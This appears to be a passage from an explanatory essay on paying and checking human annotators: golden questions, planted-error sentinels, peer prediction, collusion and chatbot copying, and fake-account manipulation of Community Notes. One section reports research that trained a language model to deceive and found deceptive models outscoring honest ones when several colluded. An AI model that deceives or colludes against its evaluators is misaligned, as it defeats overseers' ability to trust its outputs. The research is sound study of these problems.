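A hidden test item costs less than an audit because the operator can reuse it. If an expert charges $40 to settle the answer and 100 pharmacists see the item, each check costs 40 cents. Hidden test items are also called golden questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when workers know that their bonus depends on them.

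Suppose a company pays a bonus to anyone who gets at least 90% of the test items right. A longer test measures a worker's quality more precisely. If that quality never changed, the risk of a wrong verdict would shrink exponentially with the length of the test, so if the risk were 10% with 100 items, it would be about 0.01% with 400. But people who can score 95% don't need their full effort to earn the bonus, and a more precise test makes it safer for them to ease off towards 90%.

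To keep these workers at 95%, the company has to raise the pass mark close to 95%, and then some of them will fail through bad luck. Liu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, even with the best pass mark, this risk falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test items. Going from 100 items to 400 would then reduce a 10% risk only to about 4.4%.

The company could instead pay a little for each correct test item, rather than tying pay to a single pass mark. In the researchers' model, the company's loss from being unable to observe quality directly then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of test items, so using four times as many items cuts the loss to a quarter. But the company has less control over the level of quality workers choose.

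The theory also implies that test items need answers that careful people agree on. If experts are evenly split on an item, a wrong answer doesn't distinguish a thoughtful worker from someone clicking at random. Test items also have to look like ordinary items, or people will make an effort only on the test.

Liu and colleagues tested this with 90 annotators on Prolific, who each judged which of two answers was safer in nine cases. Two of the nine were test items, and anyone who got both right earned £0.50 on top of a £1 fee. Half the annotators saw test items that looked like the rest, while the other half saw the same items with an instruction on which answer to pick. When the test items were hidden, annotators who passed were right on 92.2% of the other items, and those who failed were right on 81.1%. When the test items were obvious, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The hidden items separated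 good annotators from bad ones somewhat better, but with only 45 people in each half, the difference could be luck.

To find items with clear answers, the researchers used a reward model, a program that scores answers in preference tuning, and picked the cases it was most certain about. This works well against random clicking. But cases that are easy for one AI are probably easy for others, so someone who pastes every item into a chatbot would probably pass.

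### Judgments with no right answer

Many judgments are a matter of taste, such as which of two correct explanations is clearer, so an expert auditor will often disagree with even a perfectly careful annotator. In the companion study *How Humans Help LLMs*, much the same team (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculated how many of a worker's judgments an expert would have to check to tell a fully careful worker from one who guesses on some items. Even under very optimistic assumptions, the number was about 100 to 500 for three of the four datasets they used. A company that could afford this many checks for every worker could hire the experts to do the annotation instead.

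They propose giving workers some items twice and checking whether they choose the same answer both times. In their model,

chance of giving the same answer twice = 1/2 + h(1 − d)/2,

where h is the share of items the worker treats carefully and d is how often even a careful worker's second choice is effectively a coin toss. If d is 10%, someone who is always careful gives the same answer 95% of the time. Someone who is careful on 80% of items does so 86% of the time, and a random clicker 50%.

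For datasets with many close calls, this needed fewer checks than the best possible expert review, and the only cost is the repeated items. But in the model, careless people choose at random. A careless person who always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent, and so would one who always follows a chatbot that gives the same answer each time. Repeated items are therefore a good test of attention but a poor test of accuracy, so the medicine firm shouldn't rely on them for questions about doses.

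Yupp, a company that opened to the public in June 2025, displayed several models' answers to a question side by side. Users earned credits for rating the answers, some could later exchange the credits for cash, and Yupp sold the resulting data to AI companies, according to Nico's *Paid to use AI*. It had signed up more than 1.3 million users by the time it announced its closure on March 31, 2026. Its founder, Pankaj Gupta, said it had not achieved a strong product-market fit, according to TelecomLive's *A16z-backed Yupp AI shuts down operations; here is why*. Nico adds that the founders pointed to a shift from chatbots to AI agents, and that AI companies were increasingly buying labels from experts instead.

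### Why better AI makes careful checking expensive

Operators often give annotators an AI's suggested answer and pay them to correct it. Copying the suggestion takes no effort and usually gives the right answer, so it is much harder to deter than random clicking.

Suppose the medicine firm's AI suggests the right answer 90% of the time, and a pharmacist can raise that to 99% with $2 worth of effort per item. If the firm pays a bonus for every correct answer, the effort raises the chance of earning it by nine percentage points. The bonus must therefore be at least $2 / 0.09, or about $22, to make checking worthwhile. Someone who just copies the AI would still earn $20 per item on average.

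If the AI is right 98% of the time and the pharmacist's effort still brings accuracy to 99%, the pharmacist now catches only half of the AI's errors, and the bonus has to reach $2 / 0.01, or $200. Even a pharmacist who still catches nine in ten would need a bonus of about $111, because the AI makes a fifth as many errors as before.

Yin and colleagues call this problem incentive collapse. Their proof also applies to ordinary hidden test items, because the AI gets most of those right too. If the firm tested only 5% of items, the $200 bonus would have to be $4,000.

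Their proof assumes that pay can't fall below zero, so in theory penalties could get around the result. The firm could pay $4 per answer and charge $200 for each wrong one. On average, a careful pharmacist would lose $2 per answer to penalties and have $2 left to cover the effort, while someone who copied the AI would lose all $4. But a single honest mistake would cancel the pay for 50 answers, and few pharmacists would accept that.

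Paying people for doing the work themselves is easy to abuse. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2026), Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, participants could accept an AI's answer or choose to solve it themselves. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer either way. A second group earned 3 pence, plus another 3 pence if they had chosen to solve the picture themselves.

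People in the second group accepted the AI's answer only 13% of the time, compared with 51% in the first. But they often chose to solve a picture and then entered the AI's answer anyway. The researchers put this at 45%, compared with 17% in the first group. Some of those people must have looked at the picture and honestly agreed with the AI, but others wrote that they had done it for the bonus. The second group was slightly less accurate, at 63.2% compared with 64.3%.

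A third group earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus a 6-pence bonus for solving a picture themselves, paid only when the AI had low confidence. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 65.3%. On the pictures where people tend to do better than the AI, it was 57%, compared with 50% in the first group. The medicine firm could pay more for checking answers its AI is unsure about. But that wouldn't encourage anyone to look for mistakes the AI makes with high confidence, and wrong doses may be most dangerous when the AI is confident in them.

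### Planting errors for annotators to find

Yin and colleagues propose planting mistakes in the AI's suggestions and paying people to correct them. They call the items with planted mistakes sentinels. At the medicine firm, the scheme would work like this:

1. For each item, a program decides at random whether it will be a sentinel, with a probability of, for example, 10%.
2. On an ordinary item, the pharmacist sees the AI's real suggestion. On a sentinel, the pharmacist sees a wrong one, and the firm already knows the right answer.
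3. The pharmacist accepts or corrects the suggestion without knowing which kind of item it is.
4. The firm pays a basic fee for every item and a bonus for each sentinel the pharmacist corrects.
5. The firm removes the sentinels before using the data.

Suppose again that careful checking costs $2 and catches nine errors in ten. With 10% sentinels, careful checking raises the chance of a bonus by 0.1 × 0.9, or nine percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $22. This is the same figure as before, but the firm now pays it on only 9% of items, which averages $2 per item. Someone who copies every suggestion earns no bonuses. Since the firm decides how many errors to plant, these figures don't change as the AI improves.

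| Accuracy of the AI's suggestions | 90% | 98% | 99.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy after careful checking | 99% | 99.8% | 99.95% |
| Minimum bonus if the firm pays for every correct answer | $22 | $111 | $444 |
| Average bonus per item for copying the AI | $20 | $109 | $442 |
| Minimum bonus per corrected sentinel | $22 | $22 | $22 |
| Average bonus per item for careful checking, with sentinels | $2 | $2 | $2 |

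A tenth of the work produces no new data, so the bonuses come to $2.22 per usable item. Paying an expert $40 to prepare each sentinel adds $4 per item if the firm uses each one only once. Real AI mistakes that have already been corrected are cheaper to use as sentinels because the firm has the right answers, and they look more natural than invented mistakes.

In the researchers' model, people choose how hard to work, and more sentinels or a larger bonus makes them work harder. The researchers tested the scheme only on simulated workers. One simulation estimated how many Americans approved of the presidential candidates' messages after the 2020 election, using an AI's predictions and a limited number of human labels. The full method, which also decides which items people should label, needed about 80% less money than three standard methods to reach the same precision. In a similar test on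 protein data, it needed about 70% less.

These savings depend on the researchers' assumptions about how people respond to money. The method still did better than the others when the simulated workers put in only a quarter to three-quarters of the expected effort, but real annotators might react differently to an employer that deliberately gives them wrong information.

Sentinels also don't stop people from using their own chatbot. If the firm plants a wrong dose, a pharmacist may well get the right one from ChatGPT and collect the bonus. Yin and colleagues suggest that an operator that doesn't control the AI should use tasks the AI can't do. But many apparent failures of strong models are errors in the answer key, so experts would have to check these tasks very carefully first.

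### What cheating looks like in the data

Each kind of cheating leaves different traces, and some of it makes the usual quality measures look better.

| What the annotator does | What gives it away | What can look fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks at random | About 50% correct on test items with two choices, and about 50% agreement on repeated items | Speed and volume |
| Always picks the longer or the first answer | The same pattern on nearly every item | Agreement on repeated items |
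| Pastes in chatbot answers | Long answers with little typing, and similar wording from different people | Scores on easy test items |
| Copies the AI's suggestion | Few corrections on sentinels | Overall accuracy |
| Runs several accounts | Related internet addresses and the same unusual mistakes | Agreement between annotators |
| Rents someone else's account | A sudden change in skill, language or working hours | Identity checks |

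Xu and Malkin found that copying and pasting in the browser is a relatively reliable sign of chatbot answers. Ordinary attention checks, such as an instruction to pick the third option, no longer help much, because chatbots can follow them too. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced chatbot use but made the answers worse, so an operator may learn more by recording pastes than by preventing them.

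Other signs are easier to misread. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers had noticed chatbot use. Nearly two-thirds of the 44 cited an AI-like writing style as a sign. A person who writes formally, or who uses a chatbot only to correct their English, could easily look guilty by that standard. About a third had noticed very similar answers from different workers, which is stronger evidence if the task leaves room for variety.

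Tasks that ask for clicks or ratings often produce no text to examine. Prolific's optional chatbot detector covers only open-ended questions, but about half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers. An operator can instead combine the evidence from all of a worker's tasks. Without the 21 heaviest users, the share of assisted submissions would have fallen from 1% to 0.4%.

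### When annotators recognise or share the test items

If annotators can recognise every sentinel, they have no reason to check anything else. Partial recognition is less serious. When Yin and colleagues simulated workers who thought an ordinary item was 20% less likely to be a sentinel than the true rate implied, their method did somewhat worse but still beat the alternatives.

Sharing the answers does more damage. Suppose 10% of items are sentinels and pharmacists have shared the correct answers to half of them. An unfamiliar item now has only about a 5% chance of being a sentinel, so the bonus must rise from $22 to $42 to make checking worthwhile. The firm also pays that bonus on the shared sentinels, which nobody is checking, so its average cost doubles to about $4 per item. If pharmacists have shared 90% of the sentinels, the bonus must be about $202 and the average cost is $20 per item.

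Annotators can find test items by comparing their work. If the operator gives everyone the same few test items but sends each ordinary item to only one person, any item two people both saw is probably a test. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and about a hundred test items, which they call golden questions, and warn that too few leaves the system open to attack. If each person sees 20 test items from a pool of 100, two people will have about four in common. With a pool of 1,000, they will usually have none. The operator can also send some ordinary items to several people, so that annotators can't identify a test item just because it is repeated.

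When test items leak, annotators score higher on old items than on new ones. A pharmacist who gets 98% of last year's test items right but only 80% of this month's has probably seen the old answers. A high score on test items combined with a poor record in audits can also suggest a leak.

If the operator chooses which items to audit only after annotators submit their answers, they can't tell which items will be checked. But audits alone give people little reason to look for an accurate AI's rare mistakes. The medicine firm should therefore use both audits and hidden test items. It could plant real past errors in about 10% of items, retire each one after a limited number of uses, and have an expert audit a random 1% of finished work. It should also hold back some pay until the audits are done, so that a cheat who abandons an account would lose that money.

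## Paying for agreement between contributors, and how they collude

Audits and hidden test items depend on trusted answers, which cost the medicine firm $40 each and don't exist for some matters of taste. An operator without trusted answers can give the same item to two people and pay them when they agree. The second opinion costs only another $3, and people who read an item carefully should agree more often than people who guess. But people can agree without reading the item, and an operator that sees only their answers has trouble telling whether they read it.

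### Why plain agreement fails

Suppose the firm shows each of its assistant's answers to two pharmacists, who approve or reject it, and pays each of them $1 if their verdicts match. Two careful pharmacists who are each right 80% of the time will match on 68% of answers, because they are both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. They would match every time if they both approved everything instead.

Paying for plain agreement also discourages honest people from reporting a problem that others may miss. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) illustrate this with product reviews in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, and their numbers can also be applied to the assistant. Suppose half of its answers are good, and a pharmacist approves 85% of the good ones and 45% of the poor ones. A pharmacist who finds a problem knows that the answer is probably poor, but a colleague still has a 54% chance of approving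 it. The pharmacist is therefore more likely to be paid for approving the answer than for reporting the problem, so the firm doesn't learn about it.

### Three repairs

Miller and colleagues' solution is peer prediction, which scores a report by how well it predicts someone else's. The firm turns each pharmacist's verdict on an answer into a forecast of a colleague's verdict. It forecasts a 71% chance that the colleague will approve the answer if the pharmacist approves it, and a 54% chance if the pharmacist rejects it. The firm then scores the forecast against the colleague's verdict, using a proper scoring rule such as the quadratic rule. At $1 a point, a pharmacist who has found a problem expects 50 cents for rejecting the answer and 44 cents for approving it.

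This works if the colleague is honest, so honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can earn more by changing only their own behaviour. But approving everything is also an equilibrium, and it pays 83 cents per answer, while honesty pays an average of 56 cents. The firm also has to know the 71% and the 54% in advance. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) adjusts the payments so that other equilibria pay less than honesty, but whoever sets the payments still has to know in advance how people's opinions are related.

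The Bayesian truth serum, proposed in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004), scores answers to questions of opinion. Each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the crowd predicted. If pharmacists predict that 20% of them will find an explanation confusing, and 30% do, those 30% score well even though they are in the minority. People who hold a view tend to think it is more common than others do, so they expect it to be more common than the crowd predicts.

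The truth serum needs a large crowd and doubles the number of questions. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested it by asking people which items they recognised from a list of brand names and scientific terms, a third of which didn't exist. People answered more truthfully when their pay depended on their truth serum score. But Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, point out that several other studies didn't explain the scoring to participants and told them only that it came from a paper in *Science* and rewarded honesty. That may have been enough by itself to persuade people to answer truthfully.

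The third repair suits annotation best, because it asks only for the worker's own answer and works with two people per task. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, compare two workers across several tasks and subtract the agreement that would have happened anyway:

score = agreement on the same task − agreement between different tasks.

Suppose "approve" and "reject" are each correct half the time. Two honest workers who are each 80% accurate agree on 68% of the tasks they share. One worker's verdict on one task matches the other's verdict on a different task 50% of the time, by chance. Their score is the first rate minus the second, or 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Workers who approve everything match 100% of the time whether the tasks are the same or different, so they score 0. Workers who click at random also score 0.

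Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working carefully and reporting honestly is an equilibrium under this multi-task rule, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more. This holds even if workers differ in skill or change their approach from task to task.

The firm then has to choose a price per point. Checking an item carefully takes $2 worth of effort, so the price has to be at least $2 / 0.18, or about $11. At $20 a point, a careful pharmacist earns an average of $3.60 per item and keeps $1.60 after the effort. But scores shrink when one verdict is much more common than the other, so here too careful checking gets more expensive as the assistant improves. If 95% of the assistant's answers are good, the same pharmacists score only 0.034, and the price has to be at least $58.

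*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends the rule to tasks with more than two possible answers. People also usually know more than they can report. A pharmacist sees degrees of badness but has to choose a cutoff between approving and rejecting. *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (2025) shows that under several well-known rules, only certain cutoffs are equilibria, and some of those are unstable. Paying for agreement could therefore shift the cutoff that pharmacists use, even if they all do the work.

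### When everyone takes the same shortcut

Now suppose the pharmacists choose the better of two answers, the longer answer comes first in half of the pairs, and length has nothing to do with quality. Workers who always pick the longer answer don't have to read anything, and they agree on every pair they share. When one worker's choice on one pair is compared with another's choice on a different pair, both are "first" or both are "second" only half the time. These workers score 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, nearly three times as much as honest workers.

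Someone who chose by length while everyone else worked honestly would earn nothing, because length doesn't predict what honest colleagues will choose. But the shortcut pays more as more people use it. At $20 a point, it pays better than honest work once about 12% of the workforce uses it. Paying more per point makes honest work more profitable, but it also increases the reward for the shortcut.

A better payment formula can't remove the problem completely. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove that for any rule that uses only people's reports and works without advance knowledge of how their opinions are related, there are situations in which everyone is better off basing their reports on the same effortless but irrelevant observation than doing the work. Students grading essays could use the number of grammatical mistakes,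 for example, and restaurant reviewers could use the decor. The operator can't tell from the reports alone whether people are agreeing about quality or about something else.

### Chatbots as a shared shortcut

Copying a chatbot is a more tempting shortcut than length because the chatbot's answers are often right. Suppose it is right 90% of the time and always gives the same answer to the same question. The first person to copy it will agree with an honest colleague on 74% of shared items and score 0.24, compared with 0.18 for honest work. If everyone copies it, they all score 0.50.

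Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, found that in one dataset of real labels, GPT-4's labels were more closely related to the human labels than two experts' labels were to each other. By the multi-task rule's measure, a person who pasted in GPT-4's answers would have outscored an honest expert.

Their repair is to have the operator's own chatbot answer the same questions, then group the questions by which of the two answers it chose. The operator applies the multi-task rule separately to each group. Within a group, workers who copied the same chatbot all gave the same answer to every question, so they score 0. Honest workers still score above 0 because they agree with one another about where the chatbot is wrong.

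| What both workers do | Plain agreement | Multi-task score | Multi-task score after sorting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check carefully, with 80% accuracy | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Always pick the first answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Click at random | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Always pick the longer answer | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Copy a chatbot with 90% accuracy | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

Sorting removes only the shortcut the firm has thought of, so following length still scores 0.50. Sorting also cuts the score for honest work by about two-thirds, which raises the minimum price from $11 to $31 a point. As the chatbot improves, workers can add less to it and the price has to rise.

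Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of AI answers, replacing some of the human labellers with simulated cheats. A randomly chosen honest labeller scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time, compared with 70% under the ordinary multi-task rule. For labels of hateful, offensive or toxic comments, the improvement was only one or two percentage points. Having the chatbot answer half the questions was usually enough to beat the ordinary rule.

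The method works best if the operator correctly guesses which chatbot the cheats are using. Even two runs of the same chatbot share habits that sorting doesn't fully remove. The method can also fail against people who form an honest opinion and then blend it with the chatbot's, though someone trying to save effort has little reason to do that. Some honest workers scored lower than the average cheat, so a low score is a better reason to audit someone than to withhold their pay.

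### What people did in experiments

Peer prediction theorists hoped people would settle on honesty even though other equilibria existed. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Trick or Treat*, using a Halloween game on Mechanical Turk. Each group of three or four players visited a house that gave out M&M's and gummy bears in one of two proportions, and each player secretly received one sweet. Players then said which kind they got and were paid according to how their claims compared. They couldn't talk to one another, but they played 20 or 30 rounds and could see a summary of what the others had claimed.

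In the first version, an honest group could expect a bonus of 91 cents per player, while a group that always claimed M&M's would get $1.50. The share of groups that always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%, and only about 5% of groups ended up with everyone honest. In a later version, always making the same claim earned 15 cents, compared with 50 cents for honesty. Almost no groups settled on a single claim, but none became honest. Players paid a flat 90 cents were much more honest, with two-thirds telling the truth in every round.

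The game was a hard test for peer prediction. Players knew which sweet they had, so honesty took no effort, and the instructions said false claims were acceptable. Those on flat pay played alone and had nothing to gain by lying, whereas an annotator on flat pay saves $2 by not reading the answers. The researchers tested an extension of Miller and colleagues' method, not the multi-task rule. Still, it's striking that so many groups found a profitable lie without communicating.

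Baillon and colleagues had better results with a simpler rule, in an experiment where getting the information did take effort. People who answer "yes" bet that the share of "yes" answers will be above a published expectation, and people who answer "no" bet that it will be below. If the expectation is 60% and 70% answer "yes", everyone who answered "yes" wins 10 cents on a $1 bet and everyone who answered "no" loses 10 cents. Compared with a flat fee, paying for accuracy raised the share of people who made the effort by about 23 percentage points, and betting achieved nearly two-thirds of that increase. In a health survey, betting also led more people to admit to breaking pandemic guidelines.

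The betting rule cancels all bets if everyone gives the same answer. Colluders could get around this by having one person, or one fake account, disagree. If 99 people answered "yes" and one answered "no", the 99 would win 39 cents each and could easily repay the one who lost 39 cents.

### Peer comparison against audits

An operator that audits some of the work could use peer comparison for the rest. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown compared this mixture with a simpler scheme that pays according to the audit when there is one and a flat amount otherwise. They prove that, for a large family of agreement rules that includes the multi-task rule, the mixture needs at least as many audits to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium as the simpler scheme needs. The simpler scheme also gives a stronger guarantee, because each worker does best by being honest whatever the others do.

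The length example shows why. Suppose the auditor is always right, and the firm uses the multi-task formula to compare the pharmacist with the auditor on audited items. Careful work then scores 0.30 and following length scores 0. At $20 a point, careful work earns $6 more on an audited item, so under the simpler scheme the firm has to audit a third of the items to cover the $2 cost of effort. Under the mixture, pharmacists who all follow length collect $10 on every unaudited item, while honest ones collect $3.60, so the firm has to audit 68% of the items before honesty pays better.

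A higher price widens the gap. At $200 a point, the simpler scheme requires auditing only about 3% of items, but the mixture still requires auditing 53% because the higher price also makes collusion more profitable.

The theorem assumes that workers share an observation that takes no effort, that they use the same approach on every item, and that the operator audits at a fixed rate. It also assumes that payments cost nothing, which fits grades in a university course better than wages. It doesn't cover Miller and colleagues' original method or Prelec's. If the firm could count on most pharmacists to be honest, the multi-task rule would keep the others honest without audits, since $3.60 is more than the $2 cost of effort. So the case for peer comparison depends largely on whether workers will find a shortcut, and the Halloween players found one quickly.

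One remedy is to add a few trusted raters. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if each task has even a small chance of including one, honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium. But their model assumes that workers who make no effort can only guess, so it leaves out workers who agree because they use the same shortcut. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, describe a scheme by other researchers in which trusted graders check one layer of students, whose grades are then used to check the next layer, and so on. Students in every layer grade honestly, provided that they trust the layer above.

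Zarkoob and colleagues' own proposal drops peer comparison and makes audits more efficient by varying their frequency with what the worker reports. Suppose one in ten of the assistant's answers is unsafe, and pharmacists and auditors are each right 95% of the time. A pharmacist earns $100 if an audit confirms their verdict and nothing otherwise. With a fixed rate, the firm would have to audit 44% of verdicts to justify $2 worth of effort. It could instead audit 24% of "unsafe" verdicts and 4% of "safe" ones, or about 7% overall. Someone who doesn't read the answers would normally guess "safe", and auditing "safe" verdicts less often removes the advantage of doing so.

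Other designs try to avoid paying for uninformative answers. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), people can still all give the same uninformative forecast, but almost all of them earn nothing for it. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, proposes a form of peer agreement for the ratings used in preference tuning. It is meant to reward effort and rule out uninformed equilibria, which they hope to prove but haven't yet.

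### Agreement between language models

Peer prediction can also score long written answers, if a language model does the predicting. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use it to evaluate and train other models. A small model estimates how likely a second participant's answer is, first on its own and then after seeing the first participant's answer. The first participant's score is

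log(probability after seeing the answer) − log(probability before).

An informative answer makes the other answer easier to predict and earns a positive score. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it to prefer high-scoring answers. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the model doing the predicting was about sixty times smaller. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

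Their theorems cover a participant who deceives alone, not a group that colludes. In one test with four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two participants were deceptive. With a much smaller predictor, honest answers still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and the results were mixed with three. The method's performance also varied by subject. The correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical topics, close to zero in the humanities, and −0.56 for general knowledge.

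The medicine firm could score pharmacists' written corrections the same way, but all the participants in these tests were AI models. If pharmacists pasted in text from the same chatbot, their corrections would be very easy to predict from one another's.

### Making collusion harder

Random assignment is the best defence against a ring of people who know one another. Suppose 20 of the firm's 1,000 pharmacists agree on a secret code for choosing answers. If they can pick their own items, they can always work on the same ones and score 0.50. If the firm pairs people at random, a member of the ring is paired with another member on only about 2% of items and scores about 0.01 on average. The defence weakens as the ring grows. At $20 a point, one person running 200 of the 1,000 accounts would earn about $2 per item from the code, more than the $1.60 that honest work is worth after deducting the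 effort.

Restricting communication is less reliable, because the firm can't stop people from talking elsewhere. But it can make codes harder to use by removing item numbers and showing each worker the two answers in a random order. Workers who always pick the first answer they see will then often pick different answers from each other. The firm should also hide other people's verdicts, since seeing them probably helped the Halloween players settle on a common claim.

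Hiding from workers whom they are compared with helps a little more. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that workers don't know this. If the firm also pays a weekly total instead of showing the payment for each item, members of a ring can't easily tell whether a partner has kept to the deal. But friends who trust each other don't need to check, and someone with several accounts has no partner to check on.

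These three measures don't stop people who independently judge by length or use the same chatbot, because they never have to meet. To catch them, the firm has to audit groups that agree suspiciously often. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of cheating than high agreement, since careful people also agree on easy items. Suppose an expert checks 20 pairs of answers that two pharmacists have both judged, at a cost of $800. Two honest pharmacists with 80% accuracy will typically share about one mistake, while two who judge by length will share about ten. Two who copy a chatbot with 90% accuracy will share only about two, but neither will make any other mistakes.

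The medicine firm will therefore get more out of peer comparison by using it to choose whom to audit than by paying for agreement. It can keep paying pharmacists a flat $3 per comparison and look each week for groups whose answers are unusually similar. It should also keep auditing a random sample, because if most pharmacists use the same chatbot, the honest ones will look unusual.

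## Letting a crowd decide which corrections stand: Community Notes and Wikipedia

X uses Community Notes to attach corrections to misleading posts. Volunteers write the notes, other volunteers rate them, and a public formula turns the ratings into a decision. The system is designed to find agreement between people who usually disagree, because people who think alike can agree for bad reasons. X, then called Twitter, launched it as a pilot in January 2021. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since built similar systems, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

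Wikipedia also leaves decisions to volunteers, but it doesn't use a formula. Editors undo one another's changes and argue about the result. The volunteers on both sites are unpaid, but their decisions can be worth a lot of money to someone else.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Raters can call a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The algorithm then searches for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula:

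predicted rating = overall average + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

- The overall average is a baseline that all ratings share, currently about 0.17.
- The rater term is high for people who call most notes helpful and low for people who are hard to please. It also averages about 0.17.
- The note term measures how helpful people find the note once the other terms have explained as much as they can.
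- Each viewpoint is a positive or negative number. The product raises the predicted rating when the rater and the note are on the same side, and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

X shows a note publicly if its note term passes about 0.40. The algorithm infers which side each rater is on only from the notes they have liked and disliked, and the main division it finds usually matches political orientation. Methods like this are called bridging algorithms because they favour items that people on both sides of a divide rate as helpful.

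The table applies the formula to a note with 100 ratings. In this example, raters on one side have a viewpoint of +0.5, those on the other have −0.5, and all are equally generous.

| Who rates the note | Share of "helpful" ratings | Note term | Shown? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 people from each side, of whom 45 find it helpful | 90% | 0.51 | Yes |
| 50 people from each side, of whom 40 find it helpful | 80% | 0.42 | Yes |
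| 90 people from one side, who all find it helpful, and 10 from the other, who don't | 90% | 0.19 | No |
| 100 people from one side, who all find it helpful | 100% | 0.28 | No |

In the third row, the raters' viewpoints explain the whole pattern, so the note gets little credit for its 90 supporters. In the last row, only one side has rated the note, so the ratings fit either a good note or a partisan one. The algorithm chooses between these explanations by penalising large numbers. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the penalty on the note term is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so the algorithm favours the partisan explanation. Even a million more supporters at +0.5 would raise the note term only to about 0.29.

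Supporters nearer the middle, at +0.2, could push the note over 0.40 without help from the other side. To guard against this, X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side.

### Agreement is not accuracy

The notes that X shows are usually right. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, cite an outside study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. But the formula measures only whether a note is acceptable to both sides. If people on both sides believe that antibiotics cure colds, a note that says so could score well.

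A true note can also fail because one side refuses to accept it. Suppose the medicine firm lets its users vote on corrections, and those users are divided mainly over whether to trust supplements. A correction pointing out that a popular supplement has no effect on joint pain could score 0.19, like the note in the third row, however good its evidence. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) found the same problem on X, where corrections to divisive claims often appear late or never.

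Most notes never get a verdict. In the data that Selvam and colleagues used, which run to January 2025, about 60% of individual ratings were "helpful", but X was showing only 7.9% of the notes. Another 4% had been rated not helpful, and 88% were still waiting for a verdict. Many waiting notes have too few raters. By June 2026, 54% of them had fewer than ten ratings, and ten is effectively the minimum for a note to be shown.

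An AI operator could accept slow decisions on corrections to minor points of style. If a correction concerns a dangerous dose, the medicine firm should have an expert check the prescribing information the same day.

### Faking agreement between opponents

The algorithm estimates people's viewpoints from their past ratings, so someone with several accounts can make those accounts look like opponents. Selvam and colleagues, most of whom work or have worked on Community Notes, tested this in simulations using X's public code and data. The fake accounts first rated ordinary notes in ways that made the accounts appear to be on different sides. When they all later supported the same note, their support looked like agreement between opponents.

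Fewer than ten added ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes that scored below the median over the threshold, assuming the accounts can take up any viewpoint found among real raters. With the narrower range of viewpoints that the simulated accounts reached, the figure was 7%. Notes close to the threshold were easier to push, and among all notes below 0.40 the share was between 27% and 32%. But fewer than ten ratings couldn't push any of the lowest-scoring notes, which X labels as not helpful, over the threshold. The attack is therefore better suited to getting a mediocre note shown than to promoting obvious nonsense.

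Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of manipulating one note with ten accounts:

10 × $3 for phone numbers + 10 × $0.05 for ratings = $30.50.

The $3 pays for a month of a cheap prepaid phone plan, because X requires raters to verify a phone number. The 5 cents pays for ten seconds of work at California's minimum wage. Predicting how the algorithm will score notes costs almost nothing, because X publishes its data.

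This estimate leaves out the work of building up the accounts' histories. Each simulated account first rated 100 ordinary notes, which would add $50 for ten accounts if people did it by hand. Accounts must also be at least six months old before they can rate, and keeping the phone plans that long would cost $180 instead of $30. But an attacker can use the same accounts on many notes, which lowers the cost per note.

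The estimate covers only the core formula, and X has other safeguards that make it riskier to reuse the same fake accounts. X looks for groups of accounts that keep rating the same notes in similar ways, and can discard their ratings. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, so the ratings of a group that attacks many notes may eventually stop counting. The rule requiring four supporters from each side adds little protection, since the fake accounts are already on both sides. A note that goes on display also attracts new raters, and honest ones may vote it down. An attacker who wants to keep a bad note up for weeks would have to keep outvoting them.

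### Asking people to rate instead of waiting for them

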